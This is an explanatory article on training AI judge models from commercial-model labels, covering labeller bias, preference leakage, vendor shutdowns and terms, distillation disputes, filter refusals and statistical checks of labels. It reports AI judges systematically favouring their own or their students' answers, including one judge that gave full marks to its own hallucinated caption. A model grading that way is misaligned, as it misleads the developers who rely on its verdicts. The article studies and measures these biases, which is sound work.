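Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, AGDe-Judge, which keeps GPT-4 as the main labeller and adds a cheaper assistant model that is not especially biased towards GPT-4's answers. They tried two assistants, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure has three stages.

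First, it removes doubtful labels. The assistant labels the same pairs as GPT-4, and the researchers take 1,000 pairs on which the two agree. They use these to train a small auxiliary model, Llama-2-7B, to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. They then compute a margin for every pair in the dataset:

$$t = \log\frac{M(r_{\text{better}})}{M_0(r_{\text{better}})} - \log\frac{M(r_{\text{worse}})}{M_0(r_{\text{worse}})}$$

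$M$ and $M_0$ are the probabilities that the auxiliary model gives to an answer after and before this training, and "better" and "worse" follow the existing label. If the training raised the log-probability of the better answer by 4 and lowered that of the worse answer by 2, the margin would be 6. The researchers kept pairs with a margin above 5, so they would keep this one. A small or negative margin means that the auxiliary model gives little support for the label, so they dropped those pairs.

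Second, the procedure rewrites GPT-4's reasons. The assistant lists the serious flaws in each answer without saying which answer is better, then combines the list with those reasons into a new explanation. In the essay example, the list should include one reply's mistake of suggesting debates instead of essay topics.

Third, the researchers train Mistral-7B on the remaining labels and the new reasons. The table shows the results on the OffsetBias test, next to the average of the six ordinary tests that the study reports:

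| Training data (from Auto-J) | OffsetBias | Average of six ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 62% |
| GPT-4's labels and reasons | 18.2% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5's labels and reasons | 26.9% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's labels and reasons | 36.0% | 75% |
| AGDe-Judge with GPT-3.5 | 39.1% | 77% |
| AGDe-Judge with Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 77% |

AGDe-Judge more than doubled accuracy on OffsetBias and slightly improved the ordinary results. Removing doubtful labels alone gave 27.4%, and rewriting the reasons alone gave 33.5%, which again suggests the reasons were the larger source of bias. Simply mixing GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's training data gave only 19.4%.

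Still, the repaired judge chose the deliberately bad answer about 60% of the time. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy was 27.7% at a threshold of 0, 39.1% at 5, and 23.9% at 10, which left few training pairs. If the researchers chose 5 because it did best on these tests, 39.1% somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy.

The Qwen results weaken the case for the method. Labels from Qwen2.5-7B alone gave 36.0% on OffsetBias, only 1.3 points less than the full procedure with Qwen as the assistant. Most of the improvement therefore came from not learning GPT-4's preferences, and a developer could get it by changing the labeller. The three stages mainly added the two points on the ordinary tests.

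### Preference leakage

A labeller may also favour answers from another model that was trained on the labeller's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call such a model a student of the model that produced its training data. The student here answers questions and doesn't grade answers.

The judge and the model that produced the training data can be related in three ways:

- They are the same model.
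- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

A trained judge inherits from its labeller by this definition.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, so that the copies wouldn't already have another model's style. These student models then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models compared the students' answers in pairs.

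The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The score for a pair of models is

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval, the two Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini received these win rates against each other:

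| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student averages (55.1 + 36.8) / 2 = 45.95% across the two judges. Its figure as judged by its own teacher is 9.15 points higher, or 19.9% of the average. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and its figure as judged by its own teacher is also 9.15 points higher, or 16.9% of the average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. Each judge preferred its own student, so a developer's choice of judge would have decided which student won.

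These are the average scores over both benchmarks, including three pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the researchers added later:

| Pair of models | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
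| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero doesn't show that both judges are fair, because it only measures the difference between them. If GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 like the same style, they will agree about each other's students even when people would disagree with both. To see which judges were biased, the researchers had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against these human choices, Gemini favoured its own students most and LLaMA-3.3 least, with GPT-4o in between.

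The score depended heavily on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average was 23.6% when the judge was that same model, 8.9% when it was a close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when it was an older one, such as GPT-3.5. When a new student learned from an earlier student's answers, the score was still 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on whether the prompts were the same.

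That last experiment used the original large model to judge a student's student. A developer with a trained judge is in a different situation, because that judge has itself learned from the large model. The teacher-preference study suggests that leakage would occur there too, but neither study measured it.

The score also depended on what the student learned from. Students that imitated the large model's answers had an average score of 23.6%, while the score was 5.2% for students that learned only from the large model's choices between two answers. Imitating text seems to transmit a style much more effectively than learning from choices, which fits the finding that a labeller's written reasons carry bias.

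### Where leakage was worst, and what reduced it

Leakage was lowest for mathematical questions and highest for programming and writing questions. Most programming requests have several good solutions, and a judge that doesn't run the code can be swayed by its layout and comments. When GPT-4o sorted the judges' stated reasons by criterion, leakage was also higher for matters of opinion, such as fairness, than for criteria that are easier to check, such as completeness.

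The judges rewarded their own students' answers without being able to identify them reliably. When asked whether one of their students had written an answer, they did about as well as guessing or worse. A small BERT classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers did differ.

To find out which features matter, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the characteristic style reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording reduced it to 11.2%. For LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini, none of the changes reduced the score by more than about a quarter.

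They tested remedies on a separate set of human-labelled pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge and a student of GPT-4 as one of the writers. The measure here was how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer than wrongly rejected it:

| Remedy | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking the judge to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing before judging | 18.7 |
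| One overall correction for bias | 20.7 |
| A correction estimated from similar examples | 7.3 |

Only the last one helped much. It uses a separate set of similar examples to estimate how much the judge favours its student, then adjusts the new verdict to correct for this. Paraphrasing failed here, although rewriting had reduced the leakage score in the other experiment, so developers shouldn't rely on it without testing it on their own data.

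### Does a correct answer key remove the bias?

The labeller's preference for text like its own may matter little when it has the answer key. If the answer in the key is 1,577 million dollars, an answer of 1,757 million is wrong no matter who wrote it or how elegantly. Some experimental evidence supports this, but the best-known supporting study didn't measure the preference.

In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B answer factual questions and then judge their own and one another's answers, using the datasets' reference answers. They saw no significant self-preference and credited the references for this. The judges' majority verdict never gave a model a higher accuracy than the human graders did, which fits their impression.

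But a majority vote can hide one judge's bias towards its own answers, and Badshah and Sajjad report neither a bias score nor a comparison without references. The samples were also small. Each model answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, and Llama-3.1 gave only 12 wrong answers on one and 4 on another, which left it few chances to wrongly accept its own answers as a judge. The study is good evidence that references prevent gross favouritism on factual questions, but weak evidence on whether they prevent smaller biases.

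The evidence on the other side includes Preference Collection, whose prompts contain a reference answer. The judge trained on GPT-4's labels for that dataset still scored 6.1 points lower on OffsetBias than the one trained on GPT-3.5's labels. The gap was 8.7 points for Auto-J, whose prompts contain no reference answer, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the smaller gap to the reference answers.

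Liu and colleagues don't say who wrote those references, but GPT-4 wrote the ones in the original Prometheus data, so it may well have written these. A reference in GPT-4's style could lead the labeller to prefer answers in that style. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether the judge had a reference during the OffsetBias test. If it had none, the result shows only that references in the training data don't protect a judge that later works without them.

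*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), a study of image captions, comes closer to a direct test, because people wrote the references and the same judges graded with and without them. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions. The researchers adjusted the scores for each judge's general strictness and each writer's general quality. The resulting bias score is how far a judge's rating of its own captions lies above the average rating from all 12 judges, in standard deviations.

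All 12 judges favoured their own captions, with or without references:

| Judge | Bias score without references | Bias score with references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.86 | 2.62 |

The increases don't necessarily mean that references made these judges more generous to themselves. If references bring the other judges' scores closer together, the same generosity looks larger on this scale. But references clearly didn't remove the bias. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption, which had mistaken pieces of wood for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture.

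The studies disagree less than they seem to, because their references did different jobs:

| Task | Who wrote the references | Is there one right answer? | Self-preference or teacher preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | The datasets' creators | Usually | None noticed, but not measured |
| Image captions | People | No | All 12 judges |
| Preference Collection | Probably GPT-4 | Usually not | 6.1 points in the trained judge |

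On a factual question, the judge can check an answer against the reference, so its own preferences have little effect. Many different captions can be correct for the same image, so the judge still has to choose among them even when it has a good human reference. The low leakage on mathematical questions fits this explanation, although the judges had no answer key for those questions.

Even on a question with one right answer, a model's own answers can have an unfair advantage if it also wrote the answer key. If GPT-4 makes the same mistake in its answer to the MT-Bench triangle question as in its key, the labeller will mark the wrong answer correct. This has the same effect as self-preference, even if the labeller doesn't favour its own text.

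On open-ended tasks, a reference written by one model could spread that model's preferences to other judges. In the study by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The open-weight judges agreed with one another on 76.6% of pairs without references and 81.4% with them. They also agreed more with people, so much of the increase was real improvement. Some of it may have come from a shared preference for replies that sound like GPT-4o, which the study didn't measure.

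Self-preference is probably a small problem for short answers with an independently written key, but a low overall error rate can't confirm that. If the labeller wrote 5% of the wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 1% could mean that it accepts 20% of its own wrong answers and none of the others. A developer can check by calculating error rates separately for answers from the labeller and from closely related models. Leaving the labeller's answers out of the training data, as BERT-as-a-Judge did, avoids the most direct form of the problem.

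## Depending on one company's model

A developer who buys labels from a commercial model depends on the company in four ways. The model has to stay available, it has to keep grading by the same standard, the company has to permit training on its outputs, and the model has to return a grade rather than a refusal. Problems with any of these usually do less damage to a finished dataset than to one the developer still has to extend:

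| The developer depends on | Labels already made | Labels still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Still usable, but no one can regenerate them | Must come from another model |
| Fixed behaviour | Unchanged | May follow a different standard from the old ones |
| Permission | The terms may limit what the developer does with the judge | New terms may rule them out |
| Refusals and house rules | Some topics may have few labels or wrong ones | A new model may refuse other topics |

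### When the model shuts down

OpenAI publishes the dates on which it will shut down its older models. In November 2026 the list included these snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model identified by date:

| Model | Snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
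| GPT-4o | August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

The GPT-5 snapshot will have lasted about 16 months, and the older GPT-4o snapshot about 29. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three. Preview models may get as little as two weeks.

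A developer who labels data with a commercial model keeps the labels but doesn't control the servers that the model runs on. GPT-4o labelled answers for xVerify, and GPT-4o mini, which also shuts down on 14 January, labelled the mathematics solutions in the study by Afzal and colleagues. After the shutdown, anyone with those datasets can still train on the labels, which will be no less accurate. But nobody will be able to rerun a surprising verdict to see whether it was a one-off error, test whether a clearer prompt would have prevented a mistake, or have the same model grade new answers. The only exception is that OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown.

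Developers who trained the judge itself on OpenAI's platform are worse off, because OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with its base model. They keep the training data, but from 6 January 2027 they can't start new fine-tuning jobs there, so they will have to retrain the judge somewhere else. A small open-weight judge that runs on the developer's own computers, such as BERT-as-a-Judge, has no shutdown date.

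Customers can also lose access to a current model. In 2026, US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 effectively stopped everyone from using them (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and said it would restore access. A developer halfway through a labelling job with either model would have had to wait or switch to another.

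### What to archive

Developers shouldn't rely on the company to store their records. OpenAI scheduled both its stored prompts and its evaluation graders for shutdown on 30 November 2026. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI also deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the agreement ends, with a few exceptions. A useful archive contains:

- the full prompt, including the grading rule and any examples
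- each question and candidate answer, and the version of the answer key that the labeller saw
- the dated snapshot name, since "GPT-4o" alone could mean either of the two snapshots in the table
- the settings, such as the amount of randomness, the reasoning effort, the length limit and any access to search
- the complete raw replies, including refusals and error messages
- the program that extracted the verdicts, and any human corrections alongside the original labels
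- a dated copy of the company's terms

The raw replies remain useful after a program has extracted the verdicts. If the developer later finds that the program misread some of them, they can correct those labels from the archive without the model. The archived candidate answers and keys also let the developer update labels without the model when the grading rule changes. If the developer of the 3M example tightens the acceptable error from 1% to 0.1%, the answer "1.58 billion dollars", which is 0.2% off, has to be relabelled from right to wrong. A program can find such cases by comparing the archived figures, and all the other labels can stay.

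### When the replacement grades differently

Two models from the same company can agree on ordinary examples and still differ on unusual ones. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 graded about equally well with correct keys, but GPT-5 followed false keys much more often. A developer who replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and compared them only on questions with correct keys would see almost no change, but the new labels would repeat errors in false keys more often.

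A labeller's preferences can also change. In the preference-leakage study by Li and colleagues, replacing the judge with a closely related model, such as GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo, removed more than half of the leakage. Both studies compare models with different names, so they don't show how much labels change when a company updates a model without renaming it.

A dated snapshot should protect against such updates until OpenAI shuts it down. The contract offers less protection. The May 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to notify customers of an update that materially reduces what the service can do. An update that made the model slightly stricter about rounding probably wouldn't count, even though the model's labels would no longer match the old ones.

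Changing labellers can also make it look as if the graded answers have improved or got worse. Suppose that half of all answers are right, and that the two labellers have these error rates:

| | Old labeller | New labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 2% | 6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8% | 2% |
| Labels that are wrong | 5% | 4% |
| Answers marked right | 53% | 48% |

The new labeller makes fewer mistakes, but it marks a smaller share of answers right, by five percentage points, even though the answers are equally good. The change of labeller can also mislead a trained judge. New answers usually come from newer models, so if the old labeller graded the older models and the new labeller graded the newer ones, the judge may learn to apply a stricter standard to the newer models' writing style.

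OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results before they switch. A labelling project can do this by having the new model grade a sample of the old answers and counting separately how often it changes "right" to "wrong" and "wrong" to "right". The sample should include near misses and items with doubtful keys, because the two models are most likely to disagree on those. If the developer also wants both models to grade some new answers, the old model has to grade them before its shutdown date.

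When the two models differ noticeably, relabelling everything with the new one is safest. Relabelling all 43,204 xVerify training examples once would cost about $92 at the price Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's verdicts, about 0.2 cents each. Labels with written reasons cost more, around four cents each for JudgeLM, and a newer model may have a different price. The developer can keep any labels that people corrected by hand, which probably cost the most to make and don't depend on either model. The old model's labels are still useful, because examples on which the two models disagree are good candidates for human review.

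### Permission to train a judge

OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers own the outputs they pay for, and Google doesn't claim ownership of them. But all three companies restrict training models on outputs such as labels, even when the customer owns them.

OpenAI has the clearest exception. Its May 2025 agreement bars customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, but it allows models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data" if the customer doesn't distribute them or sell access to them. A judge that returns only "right" or "wrong" fits this description well, though one that also writes feedback, like Prometheus, fits less clearly.

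Publishing a judge takes it outside the exception. This doesn't necessarily break the agreement, because the ban applies only to models that compete, and the agreement doesn't define competing. A customer who breaks the ban risks suspension and can be liable for indirect losses such as lost profits. The ban isn't on the list of clauses that remain in force after the agreement ends, so it's unclear whether it binds a former customer who still has the labels.

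OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older agreement, contain the same exception in almost the same words. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, records a newer version of the services agreement that took effect on 1 January 2026, so developers should confirm that the exception is still there before relying on it.

Anthropic's rules are harder to reconcile. Its commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, forbid using Claude to train competing AI models without approval. Its *Usage Policy*, in the version ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, requires prior authorisation to train any AI model on outputs, competing or not. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits specialised classifiers that don't compete with the company's own models, such as tools that sort content into categories, but prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for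 models". A label is a training target, because training adjusts the judge to reproduce it. Taken literally, the prohibition would rule out most of the classifiers that the page allows. Anyone who wants to train a judge on Claude's labels should therefore get written permission. This applies to personal subscriptions too, since Anthropic's consumer terms also restrict model training.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit using Gemini to develop models that compete with Google's services, and include no exception for classifiers. A small judge that only compares answers with a key may well not compete with Gemini, but Google gives no assurance of this. The rule for Gemini's search feature is stricter. Customers may not train on responses that Gemini bases on Google Search results, so they may not train a judge on labels from a labeller that uses the feature to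 check facts.

These rules apply differently depending on how a developer uses the judge:

| Use | OpenAI (May 2025 text) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong judge kept in-house | Fits the classifier exception | Needs authorisation under the Usage Policy, though the help page allows similar tools | Depends on whether the judge competes |
| The same judge, published or sold | Outside the exception, so depends on whether it competes | Needs authorisation | Depends on whether the judge competes |
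| Judge that rewards a chatbot in training | Risky if the chatbot competes | Close to a use that the company has disputed | Risky if the chatbot competes |

The last use is the hardest to classify, because the company's outputs train only the judge, which then helps train the chatbot. OpenAI and Google don't explicitly address this indirect use. A company could reasonably argue that the developer still used its outputs to develop the chatbot.

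OpenAI's agreement and Google's terms contain no general exemption for university researchers, and Anthropic's Usage Policy applies to everyone who uses its models. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* list a separate policy on sharing, publication and research access, which is worth reading before releasing a dataset. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers from disclosing outputs to third parties without permission, although Google exempts some models on its cloud platform. Researchers may therefore be unable to publish labels from a preview model.

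### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and training a judge on a commercial model's labels is a narrow form of it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. The uses it objected to included grading tasks with rubrics in which Claude served as a reward model, meaning that its scores would guide another model's training.

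Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate method in general, and points out that AI companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to competitors doing this without permission, for several reasons:

- The resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.
- Foreign developers could pass the abilities on to military and surveillance agencies.
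- Distillation weakens US export controls by helping foreign companies catch up.
- Competitors save much of the time and money that developing the abilities themselves would take.

The safety reasons hardly apply to a judge like BERT-as-a-Judge, which returns only a probability and so can't give dangerous instructions. They are stronger when a judge provides the reward for training a general-purpose model, because the labels then help make that model more capable.

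Critics have questioned both the legal basis of such complaints and Anthropic's standing to make them. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that training on a model's outputs may not infringe copyright, because copyright requires a human author and doesn't protect ideas or methods. A bare "right" or "wrong" would be especially unlikely to be protected. Even if Karim is correct, a customer can still breach a contract by using uncopyrighted text.

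Fortune (2026) compared the accusation with Anthropic's dispute with authors, who alleged that it had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The comparison fairly challenges Anthropic's consistency, but it doesn't change what customers have agreed to.

Uren doubts that the US government can do much to stop distillation, and calls its proposed measures, such as sharing information, underwhelming. A threat report that Anthropic released in September again named Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

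For an ordinary developer, the more immediate risk is being flagged by mistake. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive requests that focus on a few abilities and would be valuable for training. A permitted labelling job looks much the same, since it sends one prompt thousands of times with different answers filled in. It can also be larger than the activity attributed to DeepSeek. For example, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about a million labels, although theirs came from an open-weight model.

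Anthropic is also developing safeguards meant to make its models' outputs less useful for illicit distillation without affecting legitimate customers. If such a safeguard misclassified a labelling job as illicit distillation, it could presumably lower the quality of the labels without the developer noticing. Regrading a few hundred answers with known labels during a long job would help reveal a drop in quality.

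In November 2026, an anonymous forum user alleged that Anthropic had accused their company, a customer, of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said the company trained no models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, emphasises that the story is unproven. The user hadn't published Anthropic's message, and Anthropic hadn't commented publicly by 26 November. Whether or not the story is true, it is sensible to follow Cornelißen's advice to use a separate access key for each kind of work and log how many requests each process sends and why.

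### Refusals and house rules

Commercial models sometimes refuse to grade an answer, and sometimes a separate filter blocks the reply. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block outputs even when the customer has broken no rule. It lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Google may review apps that use less restrictive safety settings and forbids attempts to bypass its protections.

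The missing labels will mostly concern a few sensitive subjects. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 answers, of which 200 are about toxic chemicals, and half of those 200 are right. If the filter blocks 60% of the replies about toxic chemicals, 120 answers have no verdict, including about 60 right ones. An extraction program that counts unreadable replies as "wrong" would mislabel those right answers. They make up only about 0.6% of the dataset but about 60% of the right answers about toxic chemicals, so the judge may learn to reject right answers on that subject.

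Dropping the blocked answers avoids these false labels but leaves only 80 examples on the subject, probably the most harmless ones. It is better to record a block as a separate outcome, count the blocks by subject, and have people or another model label the blocked answers. The count needs repeating when the developer changes models, because the new model may block different subjects.

A company's terms also cover what it may do with the data it receives, which matters if the answer key is confidential. If a company trains its next model on the questions and keys of an unpublished test, the test no longer measures that model's ability. Outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google uses material sent to its unpaid Gemini services to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it. Google doesn't use prompts or responses from its paid services to improve its products.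 In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises not to use business customers' content to develop its services unless they agree. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to keep and review inputs and outputs for certain models, even if it has promised a customer not to retain data.

### The case for accepting the dependence

Despite these risks, a commercial model can be a reasonable choice, especially for a dataset that a developer makes once. The labels can be very accurate. With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes on the solar-cell answers than the two smaller open-weight judges.

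Starting is also cheap, because the developer needs no specialised hardware and can begin with a prompt and a few dollars. A team that needs only a few thousand labels could easily spend more setting up its own model than buying them. The price can change, with only 14 days' notice under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, but a short labelling job may be over before it does.

The dataset and the trained judge can outlast the model that labelled the data. An xVerify judge, for example, will give the same verdicts after OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o. By the time a company retires a labelling model, the judge's developer may want a newer one anyway, because the old model may label stronger models' answers poorly.

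Depending on one company's model is harder to justify when a developer buys live verdicts throughout training, has to add labels every few months, or plans to sell the judge. A shutdown or suspension can then interrupt the work, and a dispute over permission could affect the product. These developers have more reason to use an open-weight labeller, which they can keep and run themselves, if its licence permits the intended use.

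## Checking the labels by hand

The main evidence for the quality of labels from a commercial or open-weight model is usually that people checked a sample and mostly agreed with the labels. The strength of this evidence depends on what the checkers could see, how the developers chose the sample, and what happened to the labels the checkers rejected.

### Approving, labelling blind and adjudicating

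Three different procedures can all end up in a paper as "human agreement was 97%":

| Procedure | What the reviewer sees | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The question, key, answer and model's label | How often the reviewer objects to the label |
| Blind labelling | The question, key and answer | How often two separate judgements match |
| Adjudication | Only the answers on which two graders disagreed | Which grader was right about those answers |

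The labeller might wrongly mark as right a long reply to the 3M question that mentions the correct figure, 1,577 million dollars, halfway through but ends with the previous year's figure. A reviewer who sees that label may spot the correct figure and move on, but one who doesn't has to work out what the reply finally claims, and so is more likely to notice the mistake.

The procedures can also give different figures for the same labels. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A reviewer who approves labels might object to 15 of the wrong ones and no others, giving 98.5% agreement. A blind reviewer might grade those 30 answers correctly but misread 20 others, giving 95% agreement. An adjudicator who correctly settles the 50 disagreements then finds the 30 labelling errors and calculates the true accuracy, 97%. But if the blind reviewer had made the same mistake as the labeller on 10 answers,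 those would have counted as agreements and never reached the adjudicator.

Adjudicating only disagreements also misses any errors the two graders share when both are models. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, collected 800 claims from peer reviews of AI papers. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each chose one of four labels for how far a claim was supported, and a person settled the disagreements. In one set of labels, based on the authors' replies to their reviewers, the models disagreed on 320 claims, so the adjudicator never looked at the other 480. The adjudicator rejected both models' labels for 26 of the 320, so the models could presumably also have agreed on a wrong label for some of the 480.

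### How many labels to check

A sample only gives a range for the true agreement rate. One standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the agreement in the sample, $n$ is the number of labels checked, and $z$ is 1.96. For 98 agreements in 100, the interval runs from about 93% to 99.4%, so the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%.

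Finding no errors in the sample doesn't rule out errors in the rest either. If a share $e$ of all labels is wrong, the chance that 100 random labels are all correct is $(1-e)^{100}$. This is about 5% when $e$ is 3%, so 100 correct labels are still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of labels checked gives roughly the highest error rate that is still compatible with finding no errors. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 labels without an error, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

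The precision of the check depends heavily on the size of the sample and little on the size of the dataset. A sample of 100 is about as informative for a million labels as for ten thousand. The 97.5% agreement for BERT-as-a-Judge is based on 3,212 annotations, so its confidence interval is only about one percentage point wide. These intervals account only for sampling error. They don't allow for reviewers' mistakes, or for later answers that differ from the ones in the sample.

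### Errors that a random sample misses

A random sample is good for estimating the overall error rate, but it can easily miss errors concentrated in a rare kind of answer, and a trained judge can learn those errors. Suppose that 1% of the answers in a finance dataset concern companies that restated their accounts, and that half of the labels on these answers are wrong. A random sample of 100 answers will contain about one such answer. There is a 61% chance that it contains none of these wrong labels, and a reviewer who finds one can't tell that it is part of a pattern. A reviewer who checks 50 answers about restated accounts would find about 25 errors.

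This is the reason to stratify, which means dividing the answers into groups and sampling each group separately. Useful groups include long answers, near misses, items with doubtful keys, and answers written by the labeller or closely related models. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a judge checks workflows that models wrote. The hand check covers 100 items, 50 that the judge passed and 50 that it failed, spread over four methods, several generating models and four levels of complexity.

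A stratified sample needs reweighting before it describes the dataset. Suppose that a labeller marked 9,000 answers right and 1,000 wrong, and that a blind reviewer checks 100 of each:

| Model's label | Labels in the dataset | Labels reviewed | Reviewer disagrees | Scaled up to the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 180 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The reviewer agreed with 188 of the 200 labels, or 94%. The estimate for the whole dataset is 97.2%, because "wrong" labels are much rarer there than in the sample. The labeller's most serious weakness, which is hard to see from the overall figure, is that it accepts too many wrong answers. If the reviewer is correct, the dataset contains about 1,080 wrong answers, of which the labeller rejected 900 and accepted 180, so the false acceptance rate is about 17%. The false rejection rate is only about 1%.

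The 17% false acceptance rate is based on only two disagreements. Finding two in 100 is consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 0.6% to 7%, which would mean a false acceptance rate of roughly 5% to 41%. The developer should spend most of any further reviewing time on answers that the labeller marked right.

Some researchers deliberately pick hard cases. For *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), researchers without access to the judges' verdicts decided whether model-written user messages were genuine follow-ups. One set of 100 contained many cases on which two judges, GPT-5.4 and a smaller model called nano, had disagreed. The other had the natural mix:

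| Judge | Agreement on hard cases | Agreement on the natural mix |
|---|---|---|
| nano | 67% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87% | 94% |

The pooled figure of 90.5% for GPT-5.4 mini doesn't describe its performance on either set, because it depends on how many examples of each kind the researchers included. The hard set also favours GPT-5.4 mini, because it was chosen from cases where nano and the full GPT-5.4 disagreed. On a yes-or-no question, one of those two must be wrong, so the selection counts against them but not directly against mini.

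Sampling disagreements makes good use of scarce reviewing time, but the result is not an estimate of accuracy. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) relabelled short texts from the language-learning company Duolingo for features such as whether the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian. They picked about two texts where GPT-4o disagreed with the original label for every one where it agreed. They warn that this makes the set a deliberately hard test, not an unbiased sample of the company's data.

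### When nearly every label is the same

High agreement means little when almost every label is the same. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked AI models to write code for predicting risks, for example in child welfare, and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the replies. One of the grades was for whether a reply's explanation accurately described its own code. An author also graded 105 replies from newer models, with this result:

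| | Judge: accurate | Judge: inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: accurate | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| Author: inaccurate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
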